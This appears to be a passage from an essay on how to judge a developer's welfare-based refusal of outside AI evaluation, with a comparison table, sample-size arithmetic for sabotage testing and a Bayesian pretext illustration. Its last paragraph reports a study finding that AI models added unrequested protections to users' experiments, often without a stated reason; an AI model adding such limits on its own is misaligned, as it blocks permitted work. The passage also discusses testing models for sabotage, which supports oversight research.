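| Who would be harmed, and how? | Facebook cited people who had not consented, but the evidence supports this only for advertisers | Meta named no one | Claude, through sustained cruelty, if it has interests | The model, through distress that the developer does not define |
| Does a rule require it? | No, the FTC order allowed exceptions for research | No; new regulation explains the replacement, not the closure | No outside rule; Anthropic chose to make this one | No, the developer chose to refuse |
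| Same limit on own work? | No, but users had accepted Facebook's own collection | Not relevant, as Meta did not claim that the tool did harm | Mostly not relevant, as Anthropic said testing was exempt | No, its staff run similar tests |
| Less restrictive option? | An exception for the extension; Facebook offered only a partial data set | Keeping the tool open for longer, as users asked | Letting Claude leave the conversation, which Anthropic calls its main method | Fewer or milder conversations; the developer offers neither |
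| Can an outsider verify and overrule? | Anyone could read the code, but nobody overruled Facebook | Researchers could compare the tools, and the EU can fine Meta | Nobody can verify harm to Claude, and Anthropic enforces the rule | Neither, unless the developer accepts a reviewer |
| Unwelcome findings first? | Yes, but Facebook had objected for a year | Yes, but years earlier | None known | None yet, as the test has not begun |

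Scoring a company by counting its bad answers would be a mistake, because the questions vary in importance from case to case and some don't always apply. The CrowdTangle column, for example, looks bad for Meta in several places, even though Meta never gave privacy as its reason for closing the tool.

Anthropic's column would look different if the company stopped honouring the exemption for testing and enforced its rule against researchers.

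The weakest point in the hypothetical developer's case is that its own staff run similar tests. The developer could answer that those tests are necessary and that another thousand conversations would add needless distress. This is coherent, but it commits the developer to looking for ways to learn the same thing with less distress.

### Changing the test instead of refusing it

The evaluator could start by asking for fewer conversations. If the model never helped with sabotage in 1,000 independent conversations, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it helps in fewer than about 0.3% of such conversations. With no failures in 300 conversations, the upper limit would be about 1%, and with none in 100 it would be about 3%. A hundred conversations might be plenty to test for a minor fault, but even a 1% rate of sabotage would be alarming in a product with millions of users, so the evaluator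 would have good reason to insist on a larger test.

An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model can fail can also shorten the test by stopping at the first failure. If the model failed in 5% of conversations, the first failure would come after about 20 on average, and the evaluator would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one within 100. The two sides should agree on the stopping rule beforehand, so that neither can end the test when the results suit them. But stopping early doesn't shorten the test much when a model is safe, because the evaluator has to run most of it to show that failures are rare.

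Milder prompts are a less complete answer, because a model that resists polite pressure may still give in to threats, which the evaluator also wants to test. The evaluator could begin with mild prompts and use harsher ones only if the model kept refusing. This would spare a model that gave in early, but one that kept refusing would eventually face the harshest prompts.

The developer could also hand over records of its own tests. These would have to be complete, or the developer could leave out the failures. Reading them would cause the model no further distress, because the conversations have already taken place. The evaluator could then repeat a small sample, perhaps 50 conversations, to check that the records were accurate. If the developer won't share the records either, concern for the model can't explain the refusal, and the developer would need to give a separate reason, such as security.

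An independent reviewer could settle some of the remaining questions. The reviewer could read confidential records, compare how harsh the two sets of tests are, and find out whether anyone at the company had worried about distress before the evaluator asked for access. The reviewer could also judge whether 300 conversations would answer the evaluator's question, and could order the developer to allow them if the developer had agreed to be bound by the decision. No reviewer could currently determine whether the model would suffer. The developer should not be the only party choosing the reviewer.

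### Illustration: what rejecting a gentler test would show

If the developer rejects every gentler version of the test, we should be more suspicious of its ethical reason. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of refusals on ethical grounds are pretexts. Suppose also that a developer with a pretext rejects a gentler test 80% of the time, because it doesn't want any test, while a sincere developer rejects one 20% of the time. A single rejection would then raise the probability of a pretext from 20% to 50%.

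Out of 100 refusals, 20 are then pretexts and 80 are sincere. Developers with a pretext reject the gentler test in 16 of their 20 cases, and sincere developers reject it in 16 of their 80. That makes 32 rejections, half of them from developers with a pretext, so a rejection raises the probability of pretext from 20% to 50%.

Let *p* be the share of refusals that are pretexts, *a* the chance that a developer with a pretext rejects the gentler test, and *b* the chance that a sincere developer does. If a developer rejects the gentler test, the probability that its refusal is a pretext is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The table shows how this probability changes with *p*, *a* and *b*.

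| Refusals that are pretexts (*p*) | Rejection rate with a pretext (*a*) | Rejection rate if sincere (*b*) | Probability of pretext after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 33% |

The fourth row may be the most realistic for AI welfare. A developer that sincerely fears distress might reject a milder test too, because it would still put the model under pressure. If sincere developers rejected milder tests as often as insincere ones did, we could learn nothing about motive from a rejection.

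The last row represents developers that use a pretext but often accept a gentler test because they expect it to miss the flaw. Under the original assumptions, only about 6% of the developers who accept (4 of 68) would be using a pretext. Acceptance would be much less reassuring if developers could count on the gentler test finding nothing.

Repeating the calculation for each of the six questions and multiplying the results works only if the signs are independent given the developer's motive. If they are, a second sign that is four times as common among developers with a pretext as among others would raise the probability of a pretext from 50% to 80%. But a nervous legal department might both reject gentler tests and allow staff to do things it forbids outsiders, and the second sign would then add much less.

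### Published proposals for reviewing refusals

Some researchers want to make refusals easier to challenge, and others want to forbid certain reasons for refusing. None of the following proposals for AI testing has legal force.

In a position paper at a major machine-learning conference in 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that includes an appeals process for suspended accounts. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same study, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, called companies' practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome" and included independent review of access among the practices it compared. In the invented case, an appeal would force the developer to give its reasons to somebody, but a developer that wanted to avoid review could decline to offer an appeal.

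Xiao and colleagues, in a position paper accepted by the same conference in 2026, would settle the hypothetical dispute by ruling out the welfare claim. They would also reject any claim that disclosing how a company evaluates its model would harm the model. Their rule is simple to apply and stops developers from avoiding scrutiny by exaggerating a model's distress, but it would also overrule a developer that was right about the harm.

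*From Honeypot Safety to Process-Integrity Evaluation* (2026) proposes "access-refusal audits", which come closest to the six questions. An auditor would record what access a developer granted, what it denied, the reason it gave for the denial, and whether it could have offered a safer alternative such as a clean room. Evaluation reports would also have to distinguish "no risk detected" from "risk not assessable under granted access". The proposal grades access from A, for full study of a model's internal activity in a clean room, down to D, for the developer's own report. The invented developer could keep refusing the test, but everyone would see its lower grade.

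This memo has the least standing of the three. Susanne Ohlsson edited it from exchanges between Claude Opus 4.6 and a version of ChatGPT, and it states that it does not represent any of the organisations it names. Its proposal is still useful. It calls for an outside body to look for harm to the model that the developer had an incentive to overlook. At first the body would have no veto over releases, but it could compel further tests and publish its disagreement with the developer.

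Publishing every refusal would also let researchers count the reasons. Cassel and colleagues did something similar with the protections that AI models added to experiments, sorting them by whether the model gave a welfare reason, a practical reason such as safety or valid results, or no reason. They counted a protection as welfare-based only when two AI judges agreed. When the user gave no motive for the research, about half of Claude's protections came without an explicit welfare reason. A count of developers' refusals would have the same gap if companies could leave the reason blank. The count would show how often developers cited welfare and how often they then accepted a gentler test, but not which reasons were pretexts.
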